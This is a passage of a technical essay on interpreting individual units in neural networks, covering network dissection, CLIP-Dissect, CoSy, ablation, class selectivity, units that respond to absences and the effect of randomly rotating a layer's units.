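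The share of well-described units is far smaller under a stricter test. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to explain neurons in GPT-2, an early language model. For each neuron, GPT-4 received pieces of text with the neuron's activation on each word or word fragment, and wrote a short explanation of what makes the neuron fire (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024, *Automated Interpretability*). GPT-4 then predicted the activations from the explanation alone, and the explanation's score depended on how well the predictions matched the real activations.

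According to OpenAI's page on the study, just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons (about 0.3%, own arithmetic) had an explanation scoring at least 0.8, and the "vast majority" of the explanations scored poorly. The gap between this figure and CLIP-Dissect's 70% to 78% is weak evidence of a difference between text and images, because the criteria differ. A score of 0.8 means that the explanation accounts for most of the neuron's strong activations, whereas a CLIP-Dissect label only had to be similar enough to the top images.

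A low score also doesn't mean that no good explanation exists. GPT-4's explanations were worse than those written by people, and scores rose when OpenAI used a more capable explainer or had GPT-4 revise its explanations after looking for counterexamples. Language models have improved greatly since 2023, so the 0.3% figure is best treated as a result for that explainer. OpenAI also suggests that some neurons may represent many concepts at once, or a single concept that people have no word for. More words would not be enough to explain either kind of neuron.

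### Units that respond to an absence

All these methods look for something present in the images where the unit fires. A unit can also fire more strongly because something is missing. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) say that a unit encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an image lowers the unit's activation.

The mechanism requires only that the unit have a negative weight from an earlier unit that detects the concept and a positive input from elsewhere, either another concept or a constant. In one of Hesse and colleagues' examples, a unit that helps to recognise border collies responds to their features, while features of Leonbergers, another dog breed, suppress it.

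Network dissection cannot describe the second half of this behaviour, because the regions where the unit fires strongly contain no Leonberger pixels to overlap with. Adding "no Leonberger" to the dictionary would not help, since it would cover nearly every pixel in the dataset and so be far too common to match.

To find out how common this is, Hesse and colleagues took the 100 images that most strongly activated each unit in the last layer before the classifier's output. They pasted a small patch into a corner of each image, using either a random patch or one that activated the unit least. The average activation in VGG-19 was 2.98 without a patch, 2.68 with a random patch and 0.94 with a least-activating one. The patch covers less than 5% of the image (own arithmetic), so hiding part of the picture can't explain most of the drop. The effect of least-activating patches differed significantly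 from that of random ones for all 512 units in VGG-19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 in ViT-B/16, a newer type of network called a vision transformer.

These counts are less dramatic than they look, because Hesse and colleagues chose the patches for their low activation and then averaged the activation over the whole image, patch included. Any unit that some pattern suppresses was therefore almost guaranteed to show a drop. The high counts also mean that absence can't be the general difference between matched and unmatched units, since if every unit in a layer is suppressed by something, so are the units that match a concept. Many of the units also respond to a present concept, as the border collie unit does, and could get a label for that.

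A unit whose positive input is a constant is better explained as detecting the absence of something. It would be active almost everywhere except near whatever suppresses it, and its most activating images might have nothing visible in common. A person shown only those images would probably call the unit uninterpretable, but they might name the concept immediately if they also saw the least activating images.

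An experiment on skin lesions shows that a network can rely on the absence of a nameable concept. Hesse and colleagues trained a classifier on images in which every benign lesion had a coloured patch beside it and no malignant one did. They then used an established method to stop the network from treating the patch as a sign of a benign lesion. Afterwards, the network correctly classified 88% of malignant lesions without a patch but only 17% of those with one, because it still used the absence of a patch as evidence of malignancy. Extending the method to absences raised accuracy on malignant lesions with a patch to 43%.

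### Testing a new label on new images

One objection to open vocabularies is that, with enough phrases to choose from, one will fit almost anything. CLIP-Dissect's list has about 17 times as many entries as Broden (own arithmetic), and free descriptions have no limit. People also rate labels generously. When Oikarinen and Weng asked crowdworkers to rate labels from 1 to 5, CLIP-Dissect's labels averaged 3.57 and randomly chosen words averaged 2.61.

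A label has to predict the unit's behaviour on images that weren't used to choose it. If each word has a 1 in 20,000 chance of fitting a noisy unit's top images by luck, a search through 20,000 words will turn up about one that fits. That word has the same 1 in 20,000 chance of fitting a fresh set of images (own arithmetic). A label that describes what the unit responds to should do about as well on the new images as on the old ones.

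*CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) automates a test of this kind. An image generator makes pictures from the label, and these are run through the network along with ordinary photographs as controls. The score is the share of pairs, each with one generated picture and one control, in which the generated picture activates the unit more. A useless label should score about 0.5. For units in the final layer, whose meaning is known, true labels averaged 0.98 to 0.99 and random labels 0.44 to 0.49.

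Kopf and colleagues then applied the test to 50 random units from a late hidden layer of each of six networks. They compared CLIP-Dissect with MILAN, which writes free descriptions of a unit's top images, and INVERT, which can choose only from the labels of its image dataset.

| Network | Training images | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
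| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| DINO ViT-S/8 | ImageNet | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| DenseNet-161 | Places365 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| ResNet-50 | Places365 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

The objection holds for MILAN, which has the freest vocabulary of the three and does little better than chance. It gives descriptions such as "white areas" and "similar patterns" that could apply to many images. But CLIP-Dissect's labels mostly predict the units, so choosing from 20,000 words does not by itself make a label uninformative.

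INVERT's results count somewhat against the idea that missing concepts are the main problem in late layers. Although restricted to a fixed list, INVERT matches or beats CLIP-Dissect on five of the six networks. The comparison partly favors INVERT, which chooses its labels by the same kind of score, and on a second measure CLIP-Dissect was ahead on the four convolutional networks. The exception on the first measure is DINO, which learned from images without class labels. This is only one network and 50 units, but one would expect a list of class names to fall short on a network trained this way.

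A label that is too narrow can score very well on this test, like "dog" for a unit that responds to pets, because all the generated pictures show the concept in the label. A correct label can also fail, because image generators struggle with abstract descriptions like "white areas". This difficulty matters most in early layers, where all the methods Kopf and colleagues tested tended to score lower and where Broden's vocabulary was least adequate for AlexNet. Cammarata and colleagues avoided it by drawing their own test images, but they could do so only because they already suspected the units detected curves.

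## Units that do little or no work

Calling an unmatched unit "noise" can mean at least four things. The unit may almost never fire. It may fire without any pattern. It may have a pattern that depends on the network's random starting weights, so that training again from different ones would produce a different pattern. Or it may have a definite pattern that the network does not use. These claims need separate tests, because a unit with a clear and repeatable pattern can still be useless to the network.

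### Units that almost never fire

Counting the positions where a unit's output is above zero shows whether it ever fires. Some units never fire. In a footnote to *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) mention "dead feature maps" in image classifiers trained without batch normalization, a technique that rescales each unit's activations during training. They don't say how many there were.

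A dead unit can still match a concept under the 2017 formula. Because the unit is above zero at fewer than 0.5% of positions, its threshold is zero. The formula counts a unit as firing wherever its activation is at least the threshold, so, taken literally, it counts a dead unit as firing on every pixel. The unit's IoU with a concept is then the share of pixels that the concept covers. For an average colour this is 9.1%, so the unit would pass the cutoff and get the name of a common colour. The 2020 formula requires the activation to exceed the threshold, which gives the same unit a score of zero (own arithmetic).

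### Trained and untrained units

The units in these classifiers are deterministic, so the same photograph always produces the same activations, and the weights completely describe each unit's behaviour. Calling a unit "without a pattern" can only mean that no description much shorter than the weights captures its behaviour.

Untrained networks are a natural comparison because their weights are random and their units have learned nothing. Bau and colleagues also tested an untrained AlexNet in 2017, but did not report in their text how many concepts it matched. *Look, Listen and Learn*, from the same year, examined 512 units of a network trained on video and sound, and many of them correlated highly with a concept. The researchers repeated the test on a network with random weights, counting how many action classes had a unit that strongly preferred them, and did not find such a correlation.

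A match is good evidence that a unit has learned something. But a trained unit would also score low if it tracked a concept that isn't in the dictionary, so the lack of a match isn't evidence that a unit has learned nothing.

Results from partway through training are more informative about the unmatched units. MIT CSAIL, the laboratory where Bau and colleagues developed the method, has published the matches for the last convolutional layer of a fully trained AlexNet. Of the layer's 256 units, 99 match a concept, covering 61 different concepts between them, and the other 157 (61%, own arithmetic) match none. For the same network after 12,164 rounds of training, MIT CSAIL lists 88 matching units, which cover only 29 concepts. At least nine of those 88 units were labeled "mountain snowy".

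This early version had already processed about 3.1 million photographs, at 256 images per round, so it is not an untrained baseline. Between the two versions, the number of concepts more than doubled, but the number of unmatched units fell only from 168 to 157 (own arithmetic). If most unmatched units were ones that training had not yet affected, we would expect a larger fall. The evidence is weak, though, because the totals don't show which units gained a match and which lost one.

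The human descriptions also suggest that most of these units have a pattern. In the AlexNet that the raters examined, only 62 of the 256 units in this layer lacked an agreed description. If that network also had about 157 unmatched units, at least 95 of them had a description that people accepted (own arithmetic).

### Retraining from different starting weights

If a unit's pattern is an accident of the starting weights, it should disappear when someone trains the same network again from new ones. Bau and colleagues trained three more copies of AlexNet on scenes, each from different random weights. The three copies had nearly the same accuracy and similar numbers of detectors and distinct concepts, so they must also have had similar numbers of unmatched units. Even with similar totals, the unmatched units in one copy could be entirely different from those in another.

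To find out whether the same units recur in different networks, a researcher has to compare the units directly, for example by running the same images through two networks and looking for pairs whose activations rise and fall together. This needs no concept dictionary, so it can find recurring units whether or not they have names. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2015 analysis by Li, Yosinski and colleagues that compared networks this way and found that many units converge to the same set of representations.

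At least some units that recur across networks have no adequate entry in Broden. High-low frequency detectors are one example, since none of Broden's six categories is designed to capture their pattern. Similar units occur in networks with different architectures and starting weights, so the pattern is very unlikely to be an accident of either. However, these detectors come from early layers, so they provide little evidence of how often unnamed units recur in late ones.

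A unit's failure to recur in another network would be weaker evidence than its recurrence. Two networks can hold the same information but divide it differently among their units, as random rotation demonstrates. A unit in one network would then have no counterpart in the other, even though both networks use the information it carries.

### Removing units from a scene classifier

A unit may recur in every copy of a network and still have no effect on the output. Freiesleben objects that IoU cannot show whether a unit affects the output, but the 2020 study also removed units, a method called ablation. Bau and colleagues set the output of selected units in the last convolutional layer of their VGG-16 to zero, without changing anything else or retraining the network.

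They measured the damage separately for each of the 365 scene classes. The test for a class was to distinguish its photographs from those of all other classes, with the two groups weighted equally so that guessing would give 50%. They ranked the 512 units by how much each one's removal hurt the class on training images, then removed whole groups and measured the effect on held-out images. For ski resorts, the results were:

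| Units removed | Accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes (chance 50%) | Accuracy at naming the right scene out of 365 (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The four most important units for one class detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. Results were similar for the other classes. On average, removing a class's 20 most important units reduced its accuracy to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 percentage points.

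Of the layer's 512 units, 492 matter little for ski resorts (middle column), but without them the network can hardly name any scene (last column), so they are not idle. A handful of units is enough for the two-way ski resort test because most other scenes have no snow. Each class also has its own list of 20 units. The 365 lists have 7,300 places, or about 14 for each unit in the layer (own arithmetic), so a unit that is unimportant for ski resorts may well be among the most important for another class.

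Some of the 492 units may do nothing. Removing them all could give the same 2.1% if 100 were essential and 392 idle. Bau and colleagues also found that removing the units least important to the class could improve its accuracy, so some units were reducing it, though they may still be useful for recognising something else.

Bau and colleagues compared each unit's importance with its IoU by counting the classes for which the unit was among the four most important. Units with a high count tended to match a concept well, while units important to one class or none had lower IoU. This is the study's best evidence that unmatched units contribute less to classification.

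The count depends on how units rank within each class, not on how much damage results. Every class has a top four, however small the damage, which makes 1,460 places in total, or fewer than three per unit (own arithmetic). A unit that ranks fifth for a hundred classes and never higher has a count of zero. Bau and colleagues also group units that are important to one class with units that are important to none, although only those important to none might be idle.

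### Class selectivity and overall accuracy

Two years earlier, Morcos and colleagues had asked whether units with a clear preference matter more than units without one. They measured preference by class rather than by concept. For each unit, they took its average activation on the class that activates it most, μ<sub>max</sub>, and its average activation on all other classes, μ<sub>−max</sub>, and computed

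$$
\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}
$$

The result is 1 if the unit is active for only one class and 0 if it is equally active for all of them. Morcos and colleagues then removed each unit and measured the change in the network's performance over all classes.

A unit's selectivity was a poor guide to its importance. In a small network that classified handwritten digits, the rank correlation between the two was 0.095, where 0 means no relationship and 1 perfect agreement. In an 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it was −0.428, so less selective units tended to matter more. This negative relationship came mostly from the early layers, and the later ones showed none. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, removing selective units did no more damage than removing unselective ones. Mutual information, which also picks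 up units that carry information about several classes, gave similar results.

However, an unmatched unit may still be selective. A unit that is active for only one kind of scene may match nothing in the dictionary, while a unit that matches "tree" very well may have low class selectivity because it is active for dozens of outdoor scenes. Morcos and colleagues point out that they did not measure selectivity for features, so their results don't directly compare matched and unmatched units. But the results do undermine the assumption that a unit without an obvious preference must do little.

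A small loss of accuracy also does not single out unmatched units as idle. The review *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) notes of these experiments that most units have little effect on accuracy when removed. One reason may be redundancy. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) warns that removing single units can mislead if others carry the same information, because the network can do without any one of them but perhaps not all.

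The measured effect of removing a unit also depends on the value that replaces its output. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing units at their average activation did more damage than setting them to zero, at least when they removed many units from the CIFAR-10 network. A unit that rarely fires is already at zero on most images, so setting it to zero changes nothing on those images. If a unit had the same positive output for every image, it would carry no information, but setting it to zero could still disrupt later layers that had adjusted to the constant, making the unit look useful.

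Ablation also measures only what a trained network depends on, not what it had to learn. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes an experiment by Leavitt and Morcos that penalised class selectivity during training. The networks did not need selective units, and in some cases learning them impaired performance. Units can therefore be useful without clear class preferences, though the experiment penalised selectivity for classes, not for the concepts in a dictionary.

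### Damage to individual classes

Measuring accuracy over all classes can hide what a unit does. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied to Morcos and colleagues by measuring the loss of accuracy in each class, using AlexNet and ResNet-18. Removing a unit that responds to beds from an AlexNet trained on scenes reduced overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms. Removing another unit, which responds to waterfalls, reduced accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

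Such cases were common. In the last convolutional layer of this AlexNet, removing any single unit reduced overall accuracy by less than one point, but for more than half of the units, removing that unit alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. If 99 of the layer's 256 units matched a concept, as in the AlexNet that MIT CSAIL describes, then at least 30 of the units with this effect must be unmatched (own arithmetic). This is only a rough estimate because the two networks may have had different numbers of matches, but the minimum would fall to zero only with about 129 matches.

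Looking only at the worst of 365 classes somewhat exaggerates the damage, because some class will always have the largest loss by chance. But with 200 test images per class, a loss of 10 percentage points means 20 fewer correct answers. Chance should also produce gains about as large as the losses, but Zhou and colleagues found only slight gains.

Units that matched a concept better, as measured by their best IoU, tended to do more damage to their worst-affected class, although class selectivity was a stronger predictor of that damage. The relationship was reversed for overall accuracy, where unmatched units look slightly more important than matched ones.

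The two studies measure importance differently, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the 2020 finding that units important to many classes have a higher IoU. Suppose removing one unit lowers accuracy by half a point on every class, and removing another lowers it by 15 points on each of four classes. Removing the first lowers overall accuracy by 0.5 points, yet that unit may not be among the four most important for any class. Removing the second lowers overall accuracy by only 0.16 points, but that unit is probably in the top four for all four of its classes (own arithmetic). If unmatched units more often resemble the first, both results can be true. The studies also used different networks and dictionaries, which may account for some of the difference.

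Zhou and colleagues then tested whether the link between a unit's responses and its role holds across separately trained networks. They trained five AlexNets from different starting weights and, for each unit in the last convolutional layer, identified the class most harmed by removing it. They then trained a simple classifier on three of the networks to predict this class from the unit's IoU with every concept. On the other two networks, it was right for 38.7% of units, compared with about 0.3% for guessing uniformly among the classes (own arithmetic).

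A unit's job is therefore related to what it responds to in much the same way from one network to the next. The classifier received all of a unit's scores, including those below the cutoff, so it could have used the weak overlaps of unmatched units. But 38.7% is also the share of matched units in MIT CSAIL's AlexNet, so the correct predictions might all have been for matched units. The published figure doesn't separate matched units from unmatched ones.

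A less compute-intensive indicator of a unit's importance is the sum of the absolute values of its weights. Zhou and colleagues found that removing units with larger weights tended to reduce accuracy more, both overall and for the worst-affected class. An unmatched unit with very small weights is therefore more likely to be idle than one with large weights.

### When a low score and low importance coincide

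A unit with a low IoU and little effect on overall accuracy can still be important to one class, so these two measurements are not enough to call it noise. For example, a unit might respond to something that is missing from the dictionary and found in only one of the 365 scene classes. Even if removing the unit lowered accuracy on that class by 50 points, overall accuracy would fall by just 0.14 points. The 2020 comparison would group this unit with idle ones, as important to "only one class (or none)".

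Adding the missing concept to the dictionary might not give the unit a match. Under the 2020 settings, a concept must cover at least 0.04% of all pixels before any unit can match it. A concept that occurs in only one of 365 equally sized image classes would have to cover almost 15% of the pixels in that class (own arithmetic). A unit that reliably detected a small object found in only one kind of scene would therefore still have no match.

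Some units have specific jobs but are awkward to describe. In an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, Zhou and colleagues removed a unit that responds to trade signs on a white background and found that accuracy fell significantly for ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles. Zhou and colleagues give two more examples of what network dissection could miss in their extended account of the method: the corner of a room and the leg of a wooden stool. The stool leg might overlap with "chair", but too little to count as a match.

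Measuring how much removing a unit harms the network's performance on each class would distinguish a specialised unit from an idle one, but it would not be enough if the work is spread over many units. Zhou, Sun and colleagues trained one AlexNet with a form of dropout, switching off a random half of the units in its last convolutional layer in each round. Far fewer units matched a concept than in the usual network, and removing any one unit did much less harm to the class it affected most. Yet the network's accuracy was only 2% lower, so its units together did almost the same job.

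Batch normalization also reduced the number of matches, but without the loss of accuracy. When Bau and colleagues added it to AlexNet, the number of detectors fell considerably, while accuracy was 50.5%, compared with about 50.0% for the networks trained without it. The network classified scenes at least as well, so a loss of useful work is unlikely to explain the extra unmatched units.

A more direct test would be to remove all of a layer's unmatched units at once, replacing each unit's output with its average because later layers have adapted to it. If accuracy did not fall for any class, the trained network would not need the group. If it fell for some classes, removing smaller sets would help identify the units responsible, including those that can be removed alone without effect because another unit does the same work.

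## What happens to the matches when the units are randomly rotated

At each position of a photograph, a layer with 256 units produces 256 numbers, one per unit. Any weighted combination of units, called a direction, also has a value at every position, so network dissection can score it against Broden just as it scores a single unit. If random directions matched concepts as often as single units do, the units would be an arbitrary choice of axes, and whether a particular unit matched anything would be largely luck.

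### Szegedy's claim about random directions

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) claimed that random directions are as meaningful as units. They examined AlexNet and a network that classifies handwritten digits. For a single unit, they selected the held-out images that activated it most. For a random direction *v*, they selected the images with the highest value of φ(*x*) · *v*, where φ(*x*) is the list of a layer's activations for image *x*.

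The images that most strongly activated a single unit looked alike, and so did those that most strongly activated a random direction. The top images for one unit were 0s, 5s and 6s with a rounded lower stroke, and those for one random direction were 2s with a loop at the lower left. In AlexNet, too, the images in both kinds of group seemed to belong together. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning is mostly in the layer's activity as a whole, not in individual units.

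Their evidence was a few rows of images judged by eye, with no count of how many units or directions looked meaningful. They acknowledged that the top images do not explain how a layer behaves on the other images.

In 2017, Bau and colleagues took as their default hypothesis that most directions correspond to interpretable concepts. If so, replacing the units with random directions should change which concepts have a match but not how many. Under the rival hypothesis, such directions are rare, and units match concepts because training settles on a special set of axes, so the number of matched concepts should fall.

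### Rotating AlexNet's last convolutional layer

Bau and colleagues tested this on the 256 units of the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on Places. They drew a random rotation *Q*, a table of 256 by 256 weights, and replaced the layer's activations *f(x)* with *Qf(x)* at every position. Each row of *Q* contains the weights that mix all the old units into one new unit. The rows are perpendicular to each other, and the squares of the weights in each row add up to 1, so a typical weight is about 1/16 in size, either positive or negative (own arithmetic). To make every rotation equally likely, they filled a table with normally distributed random numbers and made its rows perpendicular by a standard procedure.

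The rotated units matched 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original units. At that rate, a layer that matched 61 distinct concepts before rotation, like the AlexNet layer in MIT CSAIL's published results, would match about 12 afterward (own arithmetic).

The researchers also tried partial rotations. A rotation in 256 dimensions turns 128 separate planes, each by its own angle, and *Q<sup>α</sup>* turns each plane by a fraction α of its angle. The number of distinct concepts fell gradually as α went from 0 to 1. At α = 0.5, a rotated unit still has a weight of about 0.64 on its original unit and only about 0.05 on each of the others, and at α = 1 it has no more weight on its original unit than on any other (own arithmetic). The gradual fall is what one would expect if mixing the units destroys the matches.

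Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on ImageNet. Both networks lost many matches. The scene network lost more, which they attribute to it starting with more interpretable units.

These results contradict the hypothesis that any direction matches concepts as well as a unit does, at least for this layer and this dictionary. Zhou and colleagues' images may also explain why Szegedy and colleagues concluded the opposite. Zhou and colleagues compared the best single unit with the best rotated one for several concepts. The rotated head detector's top patches looked highly consistent, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than the single unit's.

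To see how this can happen, suppose a rotated unit has a weight of 0.2 on a cat unit and 0.15 on a car unit, and these two units each range from 0 to 10 and never fire together. The car unit can contribute at most 1.5, so wherever the rotated unit exceeds 1.5 there must be a cat. Its top images all show cats, and cars appear only at lower values (own arithmetic). Szegedy and colleagues looked at the images with the highest values, whereas the IoU covers the top 0.5% of positions.

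The concepts that were still matched after rotation give a more realistic baseline than the chance level for independent pixels. If random mixtures of units can still match a fifth as many concepts as the units themselves do, passing the cutoff does not by itself prove that a unit is special.

### Why rotation loses no information

A rotation can always be undone. Turning the table *Q* on its side, so that its rows become columns, gives its inverse, *Q<sup>T</sup>*. If *g* is the part of the network that follows the layer, define a new version *g′(r)* = *g(Q<sup>T</sup>r)*. Given the rotated activations, it produces

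$$
g'(Qf(x)) = g(Q^{T}Qf(x)) = g(f(x))
$$

which is the original network's output for every image. If the next layer begins by multiplying its input by a table of weights *W*, it doesn't even need an extra step. It can use *WQ<sup>T</sup>* instead of *W*.

The equation guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. Zhou and colleagues tested whether it would, using an AlexNet that classified scenes with 50.3% accuracy. They froze its convolutional layers, then reinitialized and retrained the three layers above them. Accuracy rose to 51.9% when the retrained layers received the original activations and to 51.7% when they received rotated ones. The network could therefore learn to classify scenes almost equally well from either set of units.

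### A four-unit example

Suppose a layer has four units, for cats, cars, trees and lamps. Each has an activation of 1 on its own concept and 0 on the other three. (The numbers are invented, and all calculations in this example are own arithmetic.) Rotate the layer by half the 4 × 4 Hadamard matrix, a table of plus and minus ones whose rows are mutually perpendicular:

$$
Q = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 & 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 & -1 & -1 \\ 1 & -1 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}
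$$

The four rotated units, A to D, respond as follows:

| Rotated unit | Cat | Car | Tree | Lamp | Positive response to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | all four |
| B | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | cats and trees |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | cats and cars |
| D | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | cats and lamps |

Each rotated unit responds positively to two or four concepts. Someone looking at unit B's top images would see cats and trees and might struggle to say what they have in common. But all four original units can be recovered from the rotated ones. This particular matrix is its own inverse, so the cat unit is (A + B + C + D)/2 and the lamp unit is (A − B − C + D)/2.

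However, four concepts are too few to leave a unit unmatched. Half of unit B's firing falls on cats and half on trees. Under the 2017 settings, a concept that covers 2% of pixels needs 19% of a unit's firing for a match, so network dissection would label B "cat" or "tree". If a unit's firing were spread evenly over six concepts of that size, each would get less than 17% and the unit would be unmatched. If the firing were spread evenly over 25 concepts, the unit would be unmatched whatever their sizes, because no concept can pass the cutoff with only 4% of the firing (assuming the same images for every concept). A rotated AlexNet unit mixes 256 units, so its firing can easily be spread that widely, though the units with the largest weights and strongest activations will contribute most.

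Rotation can also reduce the number of distinct concepts without leaving any unit unmatched. Suppose the cat unit's activation on cats is 10 instead of 1. Every rotated unit then has an activation of 5 on cats and at most 0.5 on the other concepts. If cats are common enough in the images, all four units match "cat", and the number of distinct concepts falls by 75%. So we can't infer from the 80% fall in AlexNet how many of its rotated units were unmatched.

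### Unmatched units made of familiar concepts

The layer in the example represents only cats, cars, trees and lamps, both before and after the rotation. After a random rotation, a much larger layer of the same kind could consist mostly of unmatched units, even though each would combine only concepts in the dictionary. The network would classify images exactly as before if the next layer's weights were adjusted to compensate for the rotation.

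An unmatched unit is therefore not evidence that a network tracks something people have no concept for, or that information is missing. A concept without a matching unit may still have a direction. In the rotated four-unit layer, no single unit detects lamps, but one combination of units detects them perfectly. Such combinations are harder to find in a layer with more features than units, because no rotation can give every feature its own unit.

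None of this shows that the unmatched units in a trained network are mixtures of familiar concepts. Those units did not come from a random rotation and could be unmatched for other reasons.

### Are unmatched units special too?

The rotation experiment might also seem to support the opposite conclusion. The argument would be that training gives all of a layer's units a special status, including the unmatched ones, so these must also stand for something definite, perhaps something that Broden doesn't name because people have no concept for it.

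Training favoured the original axes in AlexNet, but the rotation experiment can't show whether the unmatched units were definite detectors or arbitrary mixtures. Its evidence is a total for the whole layer, and only matched units contribute to that total. MIT CSAIL's AlexNet had 99 matched and 157 unmatched units. If only the 157 in such a network were rotated among themselves, the 99 would keep their labels, so the layer would have at least as many distinct concepts as before. If the whole layer were then rotated at random, the expected result would be the same as without the first step, because a random rotation applied after any other rotation is still a random rotation. The number of distinct concepts would therefore fall at least as much if the 157 units had started as arbitrary mixtures as it would if they had started as definite detectors (own arithmetic).

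Even a special unit doesn't have to stand for one thing. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways an axis can be special. It may recur in separately trained systems, or it may align with an interpretable feature. They point out that a unit can respond to several unrelated things and still carry more information about one of them than a random direction would. If an unmatched unit does stand for one thing, it may well be something people can name but Broden doesn't list, such as a curve.

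A weaker version of the argument still holds. Whatever makes the matched units special probably also affects the unmatched units, since they are in the same layer and were trained together. This is a good reason to test the unmatched units separately, but it is not enough to predict the result.

### The missing control

One such test would compare unmatched native units (the network's own) with unmatched rotated ones, using a measure that does not depend on a concept dictionary. If the native units scored no better, there would be no sign that they were more coherent than random mixtures. If they scored clearly better, at least some of them would be responding to something definite that the dictionary lacks.

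*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) provides an interpretability index, which is the average similarity between pairs of the images that most strongly activate a direction. The index needs no labels, so it applies equally to single units and to combinations of units.

A brief search found no published version of this comparison. Szegedy and colleagues compared units with random directions, but they did not separate matched units from unmatched ones. Bau and colleagues measured the effect of rotation only with their dictionary. Raters accepted descriptions of most of this layer's units, but the published ratings include no rotated units. If people would accept descriptions of rotated units nearly as often, the accepted descriptions of unmatched units would be much weaker evidence of a definite pattern than they appear.

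A better comparison would rotate the unmatched units only among themselves. Rotating the whole layer would mix matched units into every rotated one, and a unit that responds strongly to cats could then make many random mixtures look coherent. The images should also come from the whole range in which a unit fires, since the images that activate it most can make a mixture look like a detector of a single concept.

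The same design could measure the function of unmatched units. A researcher would remove one unmatched unit at a time and record the largest loss of accuracy on any class, then do the same for random directions within the unmatched group. Larger losses for the units than for the random directions would suggest that the network uses them as units, even if nobody could describe them.

### Why training can favour single units

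In a network with no nonlinear steps, nothing would distinguish a unit from any other direction. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (Brown, Vyas and Bansal, 2023) gives the example of two layers that only multiply their input by weights, so that *f(x)* = *W*<sub>2</sub>*W*<sub>1</sub>*x*. The second layer's weights can cancel any rotation of the first layer's output, leaving *f* unchanged, so a unit in such a network could represent almost anything.

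Between its layers, AlexNet applies a nonlinear function called ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. ReLU acts on each unit separately, so the result depends on which axes the network uses. For example, if two units have the values (1, −1), ReLU turns them into (1, 0), and a 45-degree rotation then gives (0.71, 0.71). Rotating first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged (own arithmetic).

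Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which changes to a layer can pass through a nonlinear step σ. They looked for every invertible table of weights *A* that has a counterpart *B* with

$$
\sigma(Ax) = B\,\sigma(x) \quad \text{for every } x
$$

With no nonlinear step, any invertible *A* qualifies. With ReLU, *A* qualifies only if it reorders the units and multiplies each by a positive number. A general rotation mixes units, so it does not qualify. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a similar result for other activation functions that act on each unit separately, and traces it to work from the early 1990s.

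If ReLU is what makes the unit axes special, rotation should not reduce the matches once ReLU is removed. Godfrey and colleagues tested this with network dissection on three networks trained on ImageNet. A ResNet is built from blocks that each add their result to their input, and a standard ResNet applies ReLU to the sum. Godfrey and colleagues compared a standard ResNet-50, a ResNet-50 they had trained without this ReLU, and ConvNeXt, a newer design that also lacks it.

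| Network | ReLU after the sum | Matched units as rotation increases |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | yes | fewer |
| Modified ResNet-50 | no | about the same |
| ConvNeXt | no | more |

The modified ResNet-50 is the most informative case, because ConvNeXt differs from a standard ResNet in other ways too. The modified ResNet-50 still classified 76.1% of images correctly, so it worked well without the ReLU. Both networks without the ReLU had far fewer matched units than the standard ResNet. Godfrey and colleagues plot the share of units with a match rather than the number of distinct concepts, so their ResNet-50 result shows that rotation leaves more units unmatched.

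When they repeated the test on a convolutional layer inside the blocks, in both the standard and the modified ResNet-50, the share of matched units tended to rise with rotation. Native units in such a layer match the dictionary less often than random directions do, so the unit axes are not always the easiest to name. This result is harder to explain. One possible reason is that a few very active units dominate many of the mixtures, which then match the same concepts as those units, as happened with the strong cat unit in the four-unit example.

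### Rotation before and after the nonlinear step

The position of the rotation explains an apparent conflict between two retraining experiments. Brown and colleagues trained a small convolutional network to 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They then rotated a layer's values before ReLU, froze that layer and retrained the later ones. Accuracy fell significantly and did not recover, especially when they rotated later layers. Doing this to several layers in succession lowered accuracy about as much as leaving those layers untrained.

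Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, rotated AlexNet's activations after the nonlinear step, just before a layer that multiplies them by weights and could therefore undo the rotation. When the rotation comes before ReLU, ReLU sets different values to zero, and the later layers can't easily recover ReLU's original output. Rotation is therefore guaranteed to preserve the network's abilities only if the network can reverse it before the next nonlinear step.

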